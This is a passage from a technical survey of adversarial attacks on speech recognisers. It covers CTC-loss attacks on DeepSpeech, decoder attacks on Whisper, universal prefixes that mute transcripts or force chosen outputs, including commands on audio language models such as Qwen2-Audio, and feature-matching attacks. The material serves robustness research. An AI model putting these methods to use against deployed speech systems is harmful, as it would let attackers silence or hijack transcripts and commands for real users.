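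Carlini and Wagner found that longer target phrases needed slightly more noise, about 0.1 decibels per additional character, while longer original phrases made the attack easier. The two effects roughly cancelled out, although they could not establish this with statistical significance.

Three further experiments tested the attack on harder or more unusual tasks. The first used target transcripts at the limit of 50 characters a second. With one character per frame, only one alignment is possible, and the target cannot contain double letters. The attack worked but needed much louder noise. The second started from five-second clips of classical music without speech and made DeepSpeech transcribe phrases from Common Voice. This took 20,000 iterations instead of the usual maximum of 5,000. The third made DeepSpeech transcribe nothing when someone was speaking.

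| Task | Distortion in decibels | Largest change as a share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another phrase, CTC loss | −31 on average | 2.8% |
| Speech to another phrase, fixed alignment | −38 on average | 1.3% |
| 50 characters a second | −18 on average | 12.6% |
| Music to a phrase | −20 on average | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 | under 0.6% |

Silence was by far the easiest target, probably because trained CTC networks already output the blank most of the time. Graves describes their typical output as short spikes, one per label, separated by strongly predicted blanks. An attack aimed at silence only has to remove the spikes, while one aimed at a phrase must also create new spikes in the right order. Carlini and Wagner use the same idea to explain why long recordings are easier to attack. The attacker can silence the unwanted sounds and keep those that nearly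 spell the target, and a short recording has fewer to keep.

All these figures date from 2018 and come from a single recogniser.

### A loss that stops when a frame is won

The second row of the table comes from a different loss. The CTC loss keeps falling as the target becomes more probable, even if the decoder already outputs it. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the target is "ABCD" and the model currently outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but an optimiser that minimises the CTC loss will also waste part of the perturbation on making the "A" clearer.

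Their alternative compares the target symbol with its strongest rival at each frame. If y_t is the model's score for the target symbol t, the loss for that frame is:

ℓ(y, t) = max( max over t′ ≠ t of y_t′ − y_t, 0 )

This is the amount by which the target symbol is behind, and it is zero once the symbol is ahead. The preprint and Carlini and Wagner's workshop version both print the difference in reverse. Minimising the printed formula would push the target symbol down whenever it was ahead, contrary to their explanation. Their formula for silence has the same error. The corrected silence formula adds up, over all frames, the amount by which the strongest letter is ahead of the stronger of the blank and the space.

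A loss of this kind needs to know which symbol belongs in which frame. The attack therefore has two stages:

1. Run the ordinary attack with the CTC loss, and take the most probable symbol at each frame of the resulting audio as the alignment.
2. Keep this alignment fixed, start from the perturbation already found, and reduce its size while the new loss keeps each frame on its assigned symbol.

This works only if the first stage goes far enough. In the two-frame example, the most probable symbol in each frame gives an empty transcript, even though "a" is the more probable transcript, so an alignment taken at that point would give the wrong target.

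Carlini and Wagner also gave each frame its own weight in the second stage. Some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single weight large enough for the hardest one would be larger than necessary for the rest. Together, the modifications reduced the mean distortion from −31 to −38 decibels, which makes the largest change to the audio less than half as big.

The new loss allows lower noise, but it reaches zero when the target symbol is barely ahead in every frame, which guarantees the right transcript only under greedy decoding. If the target in the two-frame example is silence, the loss is already zero because the blank is ahead in both frames. Greedy decoding outputs nothing, but a decoder that adds up the paths would write "a". In Carlini and Wagner's tests with beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match it exactly.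 The −38 decibel figure is therefore for an easier task than the −31 decibel figure, and comparing them overstates how much better the new loss is.

### Raising the loss on the true text

An untargeted attack raises the CTC loss of the true transcript until some other text becomes more probable. For their audio puzzles, Hossen and Hei also penalised the size of the perturbation so that the attack would not use more noise than it needed. They minimised −c₁ · L(x + δ, y) + c₂ · ‖δ‖₂, where L is the CTC loss, x is the original audio, δ is the perturbation and y is the true transcript.

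The loss is a poor measure of how many words are wrong. Every path for the true text includes all of its letters, so the text becomes improbable as soon as one letter does. For example, a ten-letter text with ten frames and no double letters has only one possible path. If nine letters are nearly certain and the tenth has a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8, and greedy decoding gets one letter wrong. If all ten letters have a probability of 0.4 and a wrong letter has 0.6 in each frame, the loss is only 9.2, but greedy decoding gets all ten wrong.

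The gradient can make this worse. In the first case, the gradient for the lost letter has a size of almost 1, the largest possible, while the gradients for the nine correct letters are almost zero. The quickest way to raise the loss is then to make the lost letter even less likely, which doesn't change the transcript. Carlini and Wagner found a similar waste in targeted attacks. Sign steps probably reduce the problem, since they move every sample by the same amount, including those near words that are still correct. A loss that ignored a frame once its true symbol was no longer the most likely would address the problem more directly.

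WER adds another distortion because it counts a word as wrong whether one letter has changed or all of them. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 on Polish speech, raising the character error rate from 4.4% to 54.7% and the WER from 18.8% to 102.0%. Roughly one character error for every two characters thus produced about as many word errors as there were words. Misplaced spaces may contribute, since a space inside a word splits it into two wrong words, which count as a substitution and an insertion.

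There is also experimental evidence that the CTC loss is not always the best way to cause word errors. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, ran 300 steps of PGD on 918 LibriSpeech recordings. One of their recognisers used WavLM, an encoder similar to wav2vec 2.0 whose training included overlapping voices, with a CTC layer and greedy decoding. Its WER without an attack was 4%. At an SNR of 20 decibels, raising the CTC loss added 20 percentage points. An attack with the same energy that ignored the text and distorted the encoder's features added 47. (Their two tables of results for wav2vec 2.0 disagree about which attack was stronger, so the WavLM figures are the safer ones to use.)

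The same experiment allows a rough comparison between the attack and ordinary interference. At 20 decibels, the attack added 20 points, compared with 10 for a second person talking and 1 for babble noise. At 10 decibels, where both were louder, the attack and the second talker each added 46 points, so the optimised perturbation was no more harmful than ordinary speech.

### CTC models attacked in 2025 and 2026

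Researchers still attack DeepSpeech. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) applies Carlini and Wagner's targeted CTC attack to it and examines whether the perturbation also changes which speaker a speaker-recognition system identifies. Most newer targets are wav2vec 2.0 models or close relatives. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) attacks a Wav2Vec model. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) raises the CTC loss of wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT-Large. Nafez and colleagues attacked the multilingual wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and MMS-1B in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

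The table gives results for untargeted PGD attacks computed on the model under test.

| Work | CTC model | Limit on the perturbation | WER without attack | WER with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues | WavLM Base | SNR of 20 dB | 4% | about 24% |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 Large | SNR of 20 dB within a three-second stretch | 2% | 12–17% |
| Nafez and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | SNR of at least 27 dB | 19–35% | 102–125% |
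| Nafez and colleagues | MMS-1B | SNR of at least 27 dB | 13–34% | 105–171% |

The quietest perturbations did the most damage. The models can't be ranked from this result, because the studies used different languages, recordings and versions of PGD, and perturbed different amounts of audio. Nafez and colleagues used a strengthened form of PGD and recordings from Common Voice. Even without an attack, their models made many more errors on these recordings than the other two groups' models made on LibriSpeech, where transcription was nearly perfect.

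The low WERs that Xie and colleagues report for PGD are a doubtful measure of the worst case. They also trained a separate network to generate perturbations from the first seconds of a recording and a language model's prediction of the next words. This network raised the WER to between 21% and 36% when it acted without delay. That was higher than PGD in every comparison, even though PGD had the full recording and the true transcript. Both methods were designed to increase the same CTC loss, so either PGD stopped well short of the maximum, or it reached a higher loss than the network but caused fewer word errors. The published WERs don't show which happened, but the final CTC losses of both attacks would.

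The results in the table show that newer CTC models can lose most of their accuracy to quiet perturbations. None of these results comes from an attack aimed at a chosen transcript, so they don't show whether Carlini and Wagner's 100% exact-match rate would hold on newer models, or how much noise would be needed to reach it.

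## What changes when a decoder writes the text?

Unlike a CTC model, a decoder chooses each token based partly on the tokens it has already written. An early error can therefore cause later ones, and an attacker who controls the beginning of a transcript has some influence over the rest.

### One loss term per token

For a text y of U tokens, the decoder's loss is the cross-entropy, which has one term per token:

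L(x, y) = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log P(y_U | x, y₁, …, y_U₋₁)

To compute the loss, the attacker feeds the chosen text into the decoder. At the third step, for example, the decoder receives the first two tokens of that text, even if it would have written something else, and the loss measures how probable the chosen third token is. Training uses the same method, called teacher forcing. The last token normally marks the end of the text, so a targeted attack must also make the model stop in the right place.

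The gradient for each token's raw score has the same form as in CTC, but the share is always 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. The loss does not sum over alignments, and CTC's limit of one character per frame does not apply.

With teacher forcing, a recording can have a lower loss but be less reliable at producing the target under greedy decoding. For a five-token target, suppose the model assigns the first token a probability of 0.2 in one perturbed recording and each of the other four 0.9, given the correct preceding tokens. In another recording, all five have 0.6. The total losses are 2.03 and 2.55, so minimising the loss favours the first recording. Greedy decoding is certain to produce the target only from the second, where every target token is more probable than all other tokens combined. In the first, the decoder will probably choose a different first token, and the four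 probabilities of 0.9 will no longer apply because they were conditional on the correct one.

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true text, again with the true tokens fed to the decoder, so the loss doesn't measure how one wrong token affects the next. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) tried to exploit this effect. They took a single gradient-sign step on the log-mel features, using the loss on only three consecutive tokens of a synthetic sentence. The transcript changed from "any gave christina a present and it was beautiful" to "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful". Four words changed, but the decoder still wrote the last four correctly. A second method, which combined gradients from several short windows along the sentence, caused more errors in their trials.

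Xie and colleagues describe this ability to recover as an implicit language model, which can use the surrounding words to override corrupted sound. They cite it as one reason perturbations computed on CTC models do little harm to Whisper. A white-box attack on Whisper computes its gradient through the decoder, so it can corrupt the surrounding words too.

### Why the first token matters

The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack worked poorly on Whisper. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, noticed that the first token was particularly hard to push towards the target. They did not explain this, but teacher forcing may be why. With teacher forcing, every later token follows part of the target sentence, which makes it easier to predict. The first token has no target text before it, and the audio still strongly favours the word that the speaker said.

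Their remedy was to give the first token's loss, ℓ₁, an extra weight w:

L = [(1 + w) · ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_U] / (U + w)

They found that w = 1 worked well. For a ten-token target, this raises the first token's share of the total weight from 10% to 18%. In the five-token example, the average loss without the extra weight is 0.41 for the recording with the weak first token and 0.51 for the other. With it, the losses are 0.61 and 0.51, so minimising the loss now favours the recording that works.

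In multilingual Whisper, a language token comes before the first word of the transcript, and the model detects the language if the user does not specify it. Olivier and Raj attacked only this detector, using 30 steps of targeted PGD at an SNR of 45 decibels, and then had Whisper medium transcribe the audio. They used 100 Common Voice sentences in each of seven languages. The WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data, and could reach 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. For English and Italian, it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. The attack's loss did not include any transcript text, so the damage came entirely from starting the decoder with the wrong language token.

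### Models with both losses

Many encoder-decoder models also have a CTC layer on the encoder. Training then minimises a weighted sum, and an attacker can use the same sum with the chosen text t:

L(x + δ, t) = λ · L_CTC(x + δ, t) + (1 − λ) · L_decoder(x + δ, t)

Such a model can use the same weights to combine the log-probabilities from both branches when it transcribes. If an attack changes only one branch, the outcome depends on how extreme that branch's scores become. Suppose the CTC weight λ is 0.3, and the unchanged decoder gives the true text a log-probability of −1 and the target −30. If the attacked CTC branch gives the target −1 and the true text −20, the combined scores are −6.7 for the true text and −21.3 for the target, so the transcript stays correct. If the attack pushes the true text down to −100 in the CTC branch, its combined score falls to −30.7, below the target's −21.3,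 and the model outputs the target despite the smaller CTC weight.

Das and Chau (2022) found in *Hear No Evil* that the CTC branch was weaker. They fine-tuned a joint model on Common Voice recordings and attacked about 1,000 test clips with targeted PGD, using the same λ for the attack as for transcription. The targets were meaningless Latin filler, so they shared few words with the true text. The energy budget of 2.0 was generous, allowing an SNR as low as 17 decibels for a five-second clip with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. The table gives the WER against the target, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

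| Weight of CTC in training, transcription and attack | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (CTC only) | 37.5% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 | 76.6% | 53.9% | 37.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.6% | 37.5% | 20.4% |
| 0.3 | 59.9% | 35.2% | 19.2% |
| 0 (decoder only) | 93.4% | 72.3% | 49.8% |

Adding a CTC branch made the decoder easier to attack, even at a weight of 0.3. Das and Chau attribute this to CTC's tendency to produce very confident scores, as in the example above. When the CTC branch was dropped for transcription after joint training, the target WER was still 60% or more after 2,000 steps. But all these figures were still falling when the attack ended, so it may only have needed more steps.

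An untargeted attack on one branch usually damages the other too, because both depend on the same encoder. Kürzinger and colleagues computed perturbations from the decoder's loss alone, which raised their baseline model's WER from 22.8% to 89.1% when only the decoder was used for transcription. Giving CTC half the weight in decoding offered no protection, as WER rose from 18.6% to 89.9%.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tested a recurrent model with a CTC branch and a decoder. Untargeted PGD through the CTC branch, at 25 decibels, damaged the features enough to disrupt both branches, and the decoder's WER rose to 121%. A targeted attack through the CTC branch mostly failed to transfer to the decoder, whose output had a WER of 86% against the target sentence.

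### A comparison from 2022

That study of recent improvements also offers a rare direct comparison of architectures under the same attacks. Olivier and Raj tested two encoder-decoder models in the style of Listen, Attend and Spell, one built from LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) and one from Transformers. Each was trained with both losses, so its encoder could also serve as a separate CTC model. They also tested three versions of wav2vec 2.0. All the models transcribed LibriSpeech without an external language model.

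The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack ran for up to 5,000 iterations on 100 recordings. For encoder-decoder models, it used only the decoder's cross-entropy.

| Model | WER without attack | WER against target | Exact successes | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 17.0% | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM CTC | 6.2% | 4.6% | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 0% | 100% | 37 dB |
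| Transformer CTC | 5.9% | 0% | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 2.9–6.3% | 0% | 100% | 32–35 dB |

The LSTM encoder-decoder was by far the hardest to control. At 14 decibels the perturbation is plainly audible, since Olivier and Raj put the limit for acceptable noise at about 20. The attack still failed on a third of the recordings, although the low target WER suggests that many of the failed transcripts were close to the target.

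Transformers were harder to attack than LSTMs under untargeted PGD with 100 steps, the reverse of their ranking under the targeted attack. Encoder-decoder models resisted both attacks better than CTC models.

Olivier and Raj suspect that the decoder has an advantage because it makes the attack harder to optimise. A decoder adds depth, and the gradient can be less useful for finding a harmful perturbation in a deeper network, so an attack may fail even though one exists within the budget. The Transformer results support this. The encoder-decoder version lost fewer words under PGD than the CTC version, but the longer Carlini-Wagner attack controlled both perfectly. The 3-decibel difference means that the encoder-decoder needed a perturbation only 1.4 times as large.

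The same explanation is less convincing for LSTMs, because the decoder kept its advantage in those models under the stronger optimiser. Recurrence alone does not prevent an attacker from controlling the transcript either, since Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded on DeepSpeech, which is recurrent. Olivier and Raj call the reversal between LSTMs and Transformers "harder to explain". Their two attacks differed in aim, optimiser and number of steps, so any of these could have caused the reversal. Running targeted PGD for 5,000 steps on the same models would remove two of the differences, or all three if it used the same optimiser. The comparison is also dated, because these models were trained on at most 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks.

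### Whisper, one recording at a time

Whisper was trained on several hundred times as much transcribed speech as LibriSpeech contains, and it copes well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj tested whether it also withstands optimised noise. They attacked nine versions of Whisper, from tiny (39 million parameters) to large (1.55 billion), and compared them with a LibriSpeech-trained Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit. All ten models used beam search with five candidates.

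Untargeted PGD ran for 200 steps on each of 75 recordings. The targeted attack, with the extra weight on the first token, ran for up to 2,000 steps on each of 17 recordings, always with the same target sentence. It took about 25 minutes per recording for Whisper medium on an A100 graphics card, which probably explains the small sample. In the table, "en" marks an English-only version.

| Model | No attack | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB | Targeted successes | SNR of targeted attack |
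|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Whisper tiny.en | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 94% | 41 dB |
| Whisper medium.en | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% | 76% | 41 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 82% | 37 dB |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 53% | 32 dB |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 65% | 30 dB |
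| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 82% | 27 dB |

The perturbation at 40 decibels has a hundredth of the amplitude of the white noise at 0 decibels, yet it did slightly more damage to Whisper large. The SpeechBrain model is similar in size to Whisper small and performs far worse in white noise, but PGD at 35 decibels affected the two almost equally. Training on a large dataset had improved Whisper's average performance in noise but not its worst case.

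Larger versions of Whisper lost fewer words to PGD. They may be more robust, or 200 steps may fall further short of the maximum in a bigger network. The targeted results do not settle this, since each of the 17 recordings changes the success rate by almost six percentage points. Olivier and Raj also say that they counted a success only above 30 decibels, but the averages for medium and large are 29.5 and 26.6. The 82% for Whisper large therefore seems to include louder perturbations than their rule allows.

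The 2026 evidence on newer large versions of Whisper is less direct. Nafez and colleagues tested Whisper medium and large-v3-turbo, among other models, at an SNR of at least 27 decibels. They computed perturbations on the public models and applied them to privately fine-tuned copies, where the average WER over four models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Two of the four were CTC models, so the average is weak evidence about Whisper alone. Liao and colleagues raised Whisper large's WER to 53% with audio resynthesised from altered features and optimised on Whisper small.

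### A sound that ends the transcript

The decoder stops as soon as it writes the end-of-text token. If that is the first token, the transcript is empty. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for one short sound that would cause this when placed before any recording. Their objective has a single term per recording, summed over a training set:

maximise Σ log P(first token = end of text | prefix followed by x)

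The prefix lasted 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. As in PGD, they clipped every sample after each update, keeping it between −0.02 and 0.02. They trained one prefix for each of eight Whisper versions, up to the medium size, on one part of LibriSpeech and tested it on another.

With the prefix, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the test transcripts came out empty, while random noise of the same length did not have this effect. The success rate stayed above 92% on three other English collections. It fell sharply when the larger multilingual versions translated speech instead of transcribing it. For Whisper medium, it dropped to between 10% and 51%, depending on the language. The prefix was trained to end a transcription, and a different task token before the text was enough to weaken it.

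The few failures were mostly on long recordings. For Whisper medium, the transcripts in these cases averaged 43 words without the attack and 25 with it, and nearly all the errors were deletions. Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly the first token's probability depended on each part of the audio. The gradient was much larger for the prefix than for the speech when the attack succeeded, and smaller when it failed.

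Several differences may explain why the prefix succeeds even though the first token was hard to change in Olivier and Raj's targeted attack. The prefix occupies a stretch with no competing speech, can be several times louder than their untargeted perturbations, and has to produce only one token. Ending the transcript early may also be easy, much as silence was the easiest target for DeepSpeech.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that a quarter of the amplitude was still effective on the tiny and small English versions. They also tried a looser objective, which rewards the end-of-text token at any of the first few positions. In one experiment on the tiny version, the looser objective muted 98% of recordings and the strict one muted 80%. On the small version, the looser objective muted only 22%, compared with 95% for the strict one, but training with the looser objective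 had not converged. Most of their results come from single runs, and their main comparison table gives quite different values for the same models, so the benefit of the looser objective remains unproven.

### When the decoder is a large language model

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applied the muting objective to two recognisers with LLM decoders. Qwen2-Audio joins the Whisper large-v3 encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model, and Granite-Speech joins a different encoder to an 8-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the share of LibriSpeech recordings with an empty transcript, under greedy decoding and under beam search with five candidates.

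| Prefix length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

The length that was enough for Whisper medium failed on both models, but five times that length muted almost everything under greedy decoding. Ma and colleagues suggest that the shorter length failed because the models are roughly nine times the size of Whisper medium. Raina and colleagues also found that larger Whisper versions resisted shortened prefixes better. However, Qwen2-Audio also has a larger encoder than any model in the earlier tests, so its language model may not fully explain its resistance.

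Beam search protected Granite-Speech from empty transcripts much better than from errors. With the 1.6-second prefix, it cut the share of empty transcripts from 74% to 17%, but the WER was 69% with or without it. Keeping several candidate beginnings prevented the model from stopping immediately but did not recover the right words. Measuring only the share of empty transcripts would therefore greatly overstate how well beam search worked as a defence.

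Liu and colleagues later built prefixes that make a recogniser output a chosen transcript instead of silencing it. These prefixes succeeded in 93.4% of cases on average across 13 recognisers. Other attacks on systems with LLM decoders optimise the perturbation without using the decoder. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) reports average success rates of 73% to 93% for three chosen commands, with perturbations trained on the encoder alone. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), Zhang, Mi and colleagues also use no text loss, and instead push the features of several encoders away from the values they take on clean audio.

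## How does an attack on internal features work?

A recogniser computes feature vectors before it writes any text, and an attacker can target those vectors directly. The PGD loop stays the same, but the score is a distance between two sets of features instead of a loss on words. The attacker doesn't have to specify a transcript, but a good score no longer means that the transcript has changed.

### Three attacks called "feature-space"

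Researchers use "feature-space" for three different attacks. The main one here changes the waveform and uses a distance between internal features as its objective. Like an attack on the recognition loss, it has a budget that limits how much the audio samples can change, so one can compare the two attacks at the same noise level.

Other attacks change the spectrogram itself. Kürzinger and colleagues, for example, took a gradient-sign step on log-mel features. The altered spectrogram may not correspond to any recording. With 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, neighbouring columns share 15 milliseconds of audio, so a change to the waveform can rarely alter one column without altering the next.

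*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) reports a simpler way to detect attacks on Vggvox, a network that identifies speakers from spectrograms. The upper half of the Fourier transform of real audio mirrors the lower half, and Vggvox keeps both. FGSM and PGD changed the halves separately, breaking the symmetry, and one line of code detected every adversarial example. An attacker who knows about the check can preserve the symmetry, but needs a larger perturbation and more computation. Attacks on the waveform preserve the symmetry automatically.

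In the attack by Liao and colleagues, a frozen encoder computes the internal features of the clean recording, the attacker adds a perturbation to them, and a vocoder (a network that synthesises audio from features) produces a new waveform. The budget limits the change in the features, not in the audio samples. The attacker uses the recognition loss on the true transcript as the score, so "feature-space" here describes only what the attacker changes.

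### Matching and displacement

Let h(x) stand for the features that the recogniser computes from recording x at some chosen layer. Feature matching needs a second recording, the guide g, and moves the features towards those of the guide:

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − h(g)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Feature displacement moves them away from where they started:

maximise ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Matching corresponds to a targeted attack, and displacement corresponds to an untargeted one. Squaring the distance simplifies the derivative without changing which perturbation is best.

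Both objectives also have a version based on the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Matching minimises 1 − cos(h(x + δ), h(g)), and displacement minimises cos(h(x + δ), h(x)). The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. If an attack moves a feature vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5, but the cosine is still 1. This is reasonable if the next layer rescales its input to a standard length. Otherwise, the cosine does not measure a change that could affect that layer's output.

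Olivier and Raj attacked wav2vec 2.0 using the squared distance between features taken after the Transformer layers. They ran 500 steps of PGD with a limit on the largest change. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used the cosine version of displacement on models that answer questions about videos with sound. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) used cosine matching on speech recognisers.

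Displacing the features needs no transcript because the clean recording provides the reference, so it works even on encoders that cannot produce text. Olivier and Raj computed their perturbations on a wav2vec 2.0 encoder pretrained only on untranscribed speech, which has no recognition loss to attack. Liu and colleagues used displacement because their prefix had to work on any speech that followed it, and the correct text differs between recordings. They replaced the text loss with the mean squared difference between the encoder's features with and without the prefix.

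With matching, the guide replaces the target text. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists a target image and a chosen layer, but no target label, as requirements for the original image version. The text still matters indirectly, because an attacker who wants a particular sentence will choose a guide that contains it.

### Where matching comes from

Attacks that match internal features began with images. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) changed one photograph slightly so that its internal features resembled those of an unrelated photograph. In one example, a picture of a car produced almost the same activations as a picture of a dog. They minimised the squared Euclidean distance between the two images' features and usually allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They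 used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from past gradients and keeps every pixel within its limits.

Matching the guide's features usually changed the predicted label to the guide's as well, even though the objective contained no labels. In a test on 100 random pairs of photographs, using features from a late layer called FC7, the classifier Caffenet returned the guide's label in 95% of cases and never returned the original photograph's label. Several other networks returned the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

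The altered features also resembled those of natural images. In 71% of Caffenet pairs, the altered photograph and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the features of natural images. Attacks that optimised only for a wrong label produced features that fitted poorly among those of natural images.

The attack brought the features much closer to the guide at some layers than at others. The table gives the average distance to the guide after the attack, as a share of the distance before it.

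| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Second convolutional layer | FC7, a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 32% |
| 10 | 66% | 12% |
| 15 | 57% | 7% |
| 25 | 45% | 5% |

Sabour and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained Caffenet with random weights. At FC7, the remaining distance was 34% at the smallest budget and 12% at the next, almost the same as in the trained network. The architecture alone may therefore explain much of the attack's success, and a small remaining distance is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

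Matching also failed in some cases. Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the limit for handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures until traces of the guide became visible. After they fine-tuned Caffenet on a collection of photographic styles, matching still worked on the raw class scores, but at FC7 the result often remained far from the guide. They suspect that fine-tuning distorted the layer, so that Euclidean distance in it was no longer very meaningful. Recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0 are also fine-tuned encoders, so a distance that works before fine-tuning may be less useful afterwards.

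### Choosing a layer

Travers and colleagues extended matching to audio and believed they were the first to do so with gradients. They studied speaker identification rather than speech recognition. They tried matching the spectrogram and two internal layers of Vggvox, while limiting how much any sample could change.

The spectrogram was the worst choice because a recording can be approximately reconstructed from it and people hear differences in frequency. A completely successful attack would therefore produce a recording that sounds like the guide. Deep layers do not have this problem. A useful layer must discard enough information that two recordings can sound different but have similar features.

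Travers and colleagues report that attacks on deeper layers needed less distortion, although even the best of these needed more than an attack on the classifier's own loss. They call the first fully connected layer "shallow" and the third convolutional layer "deep", but convolutional layers come first in a network of this type, so the two labels may have been swapped. Sabour and colleagues' distances support the general finding, at least for images.

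Jin and colleagues chose lower layers because they wanted perturbations that would also work on other recognisers. Lower layers represent basic acoustic patterns that many models share, while higher layers depend more on a particular model's training. The best layer to attack therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to change the output of the model used to compute the perturbation or that of a different model.

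### Frames, pooling and the length of the guide

A speech encoder outputs a sequence of vectors for each clip, rather than the single vector per image that an image classifier's late layer produces. At 50 vectors a second, a five-second clip yields about 250. The attacker can compare two sequences position by position or first pool each one into a single vector, for example by averaging.

Averaging the features discards their order. If one word has features (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) whichever word comes first, so matching the average cannot enforce the right word order. An averaged objective suits displacement better, where any wrong transcript will do, but even there, changes to individual vectors can cancel out. If one vector moves by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0), the average does not change.

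Comparing vectors position by position preserves their order but is sensitive to timing. A recording and a copy delayed by a fifth of a second contain the same words, but their vectors are ten positions apart, so the measured distance may be large. This affects Liu and colleagues' objective because a one-second prefix shifts all the speech by about 50 positions in Whisper. Even a silent prefix would produce a large difference from the clean features, so part of the score reflects the delay rather than damage.

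Hussain and colleagues tried both kinds of comparison. One objective pooled the whole audio input into a single vector, and the other compared hidden states at each position and averaged the cosines over all positions and layers. On one set of questions, the single-vector objective changed 89% of correct answers, while the position-by-position objective changed 15%. Pooling may not be the reason for the gap, because the two objectives also acted on different parts of the model.

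A position-by-position match also requires sequences of equal length. For each recording, Travers and colleagues picked a random guide of the same duration from LibriSpeech. If none existed, they cut the closest longer recording to fit. Cutting is fairly harmless when the goal is to imitate a voice, but in speech recognition it can remove the last word of the target sentence, so the attacker must run the recogniser on the shortened guide to see what text it gives. Liu and colleagues instead filled the shorter sequence with zeros. If a matching attack did this, it would have to produce features that may not belong to any sound, including silence.

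Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds, so the original and the guide have the same length, but their words start at different times. Matching features position by position makes the attack copy the guide's timing, whereas the CTC loss allows any alignment of the target text. A guide spoken at a similar pace to the original might need a smaller perturbation, because more of its silences would already line up with the original's.

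### Why displacement needs a random start

Displacement has no gradient at the clean recording. Let J be the Jacobian of the encoder, a table of derivatives with one row per feature and one column per audio sample. Each entry is the rate at which a feature changes as a sample increases. The gradient of the displacement objective is:

∇‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖² = 2 · J(x + δ)ᵀ · (h(x + δ) − h(x))

At δ = 0, the two features in the last bracket are equal, so the whole product is zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so PGD never moves from the clean recording, however many iterations it runs, and the WER stays at its value without an attack. Someone who starts PGD at δ = 0 could therefore mistake the encoder for a perfectly robust one.

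The attack starts from a small random perturbation because the gradient of the squared feature distance is zero at δ = 0. Once the features differ slightly, the gradient gives a direction that increases the difference. The cosine version also needs a random start, because cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1 when δ = 0 and its gradient there is zero. The unsquared distance has a sharp corner at δ = 0, so its gradient is undefined there.

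Matching can start from a zero perturbation because the guide's features differ from those of the clean recording, but Jin and colleagues start from a random perturbation.

### Which way displacement pushes

For small perturbations, one can treat the encoder as linear:

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + Jδ

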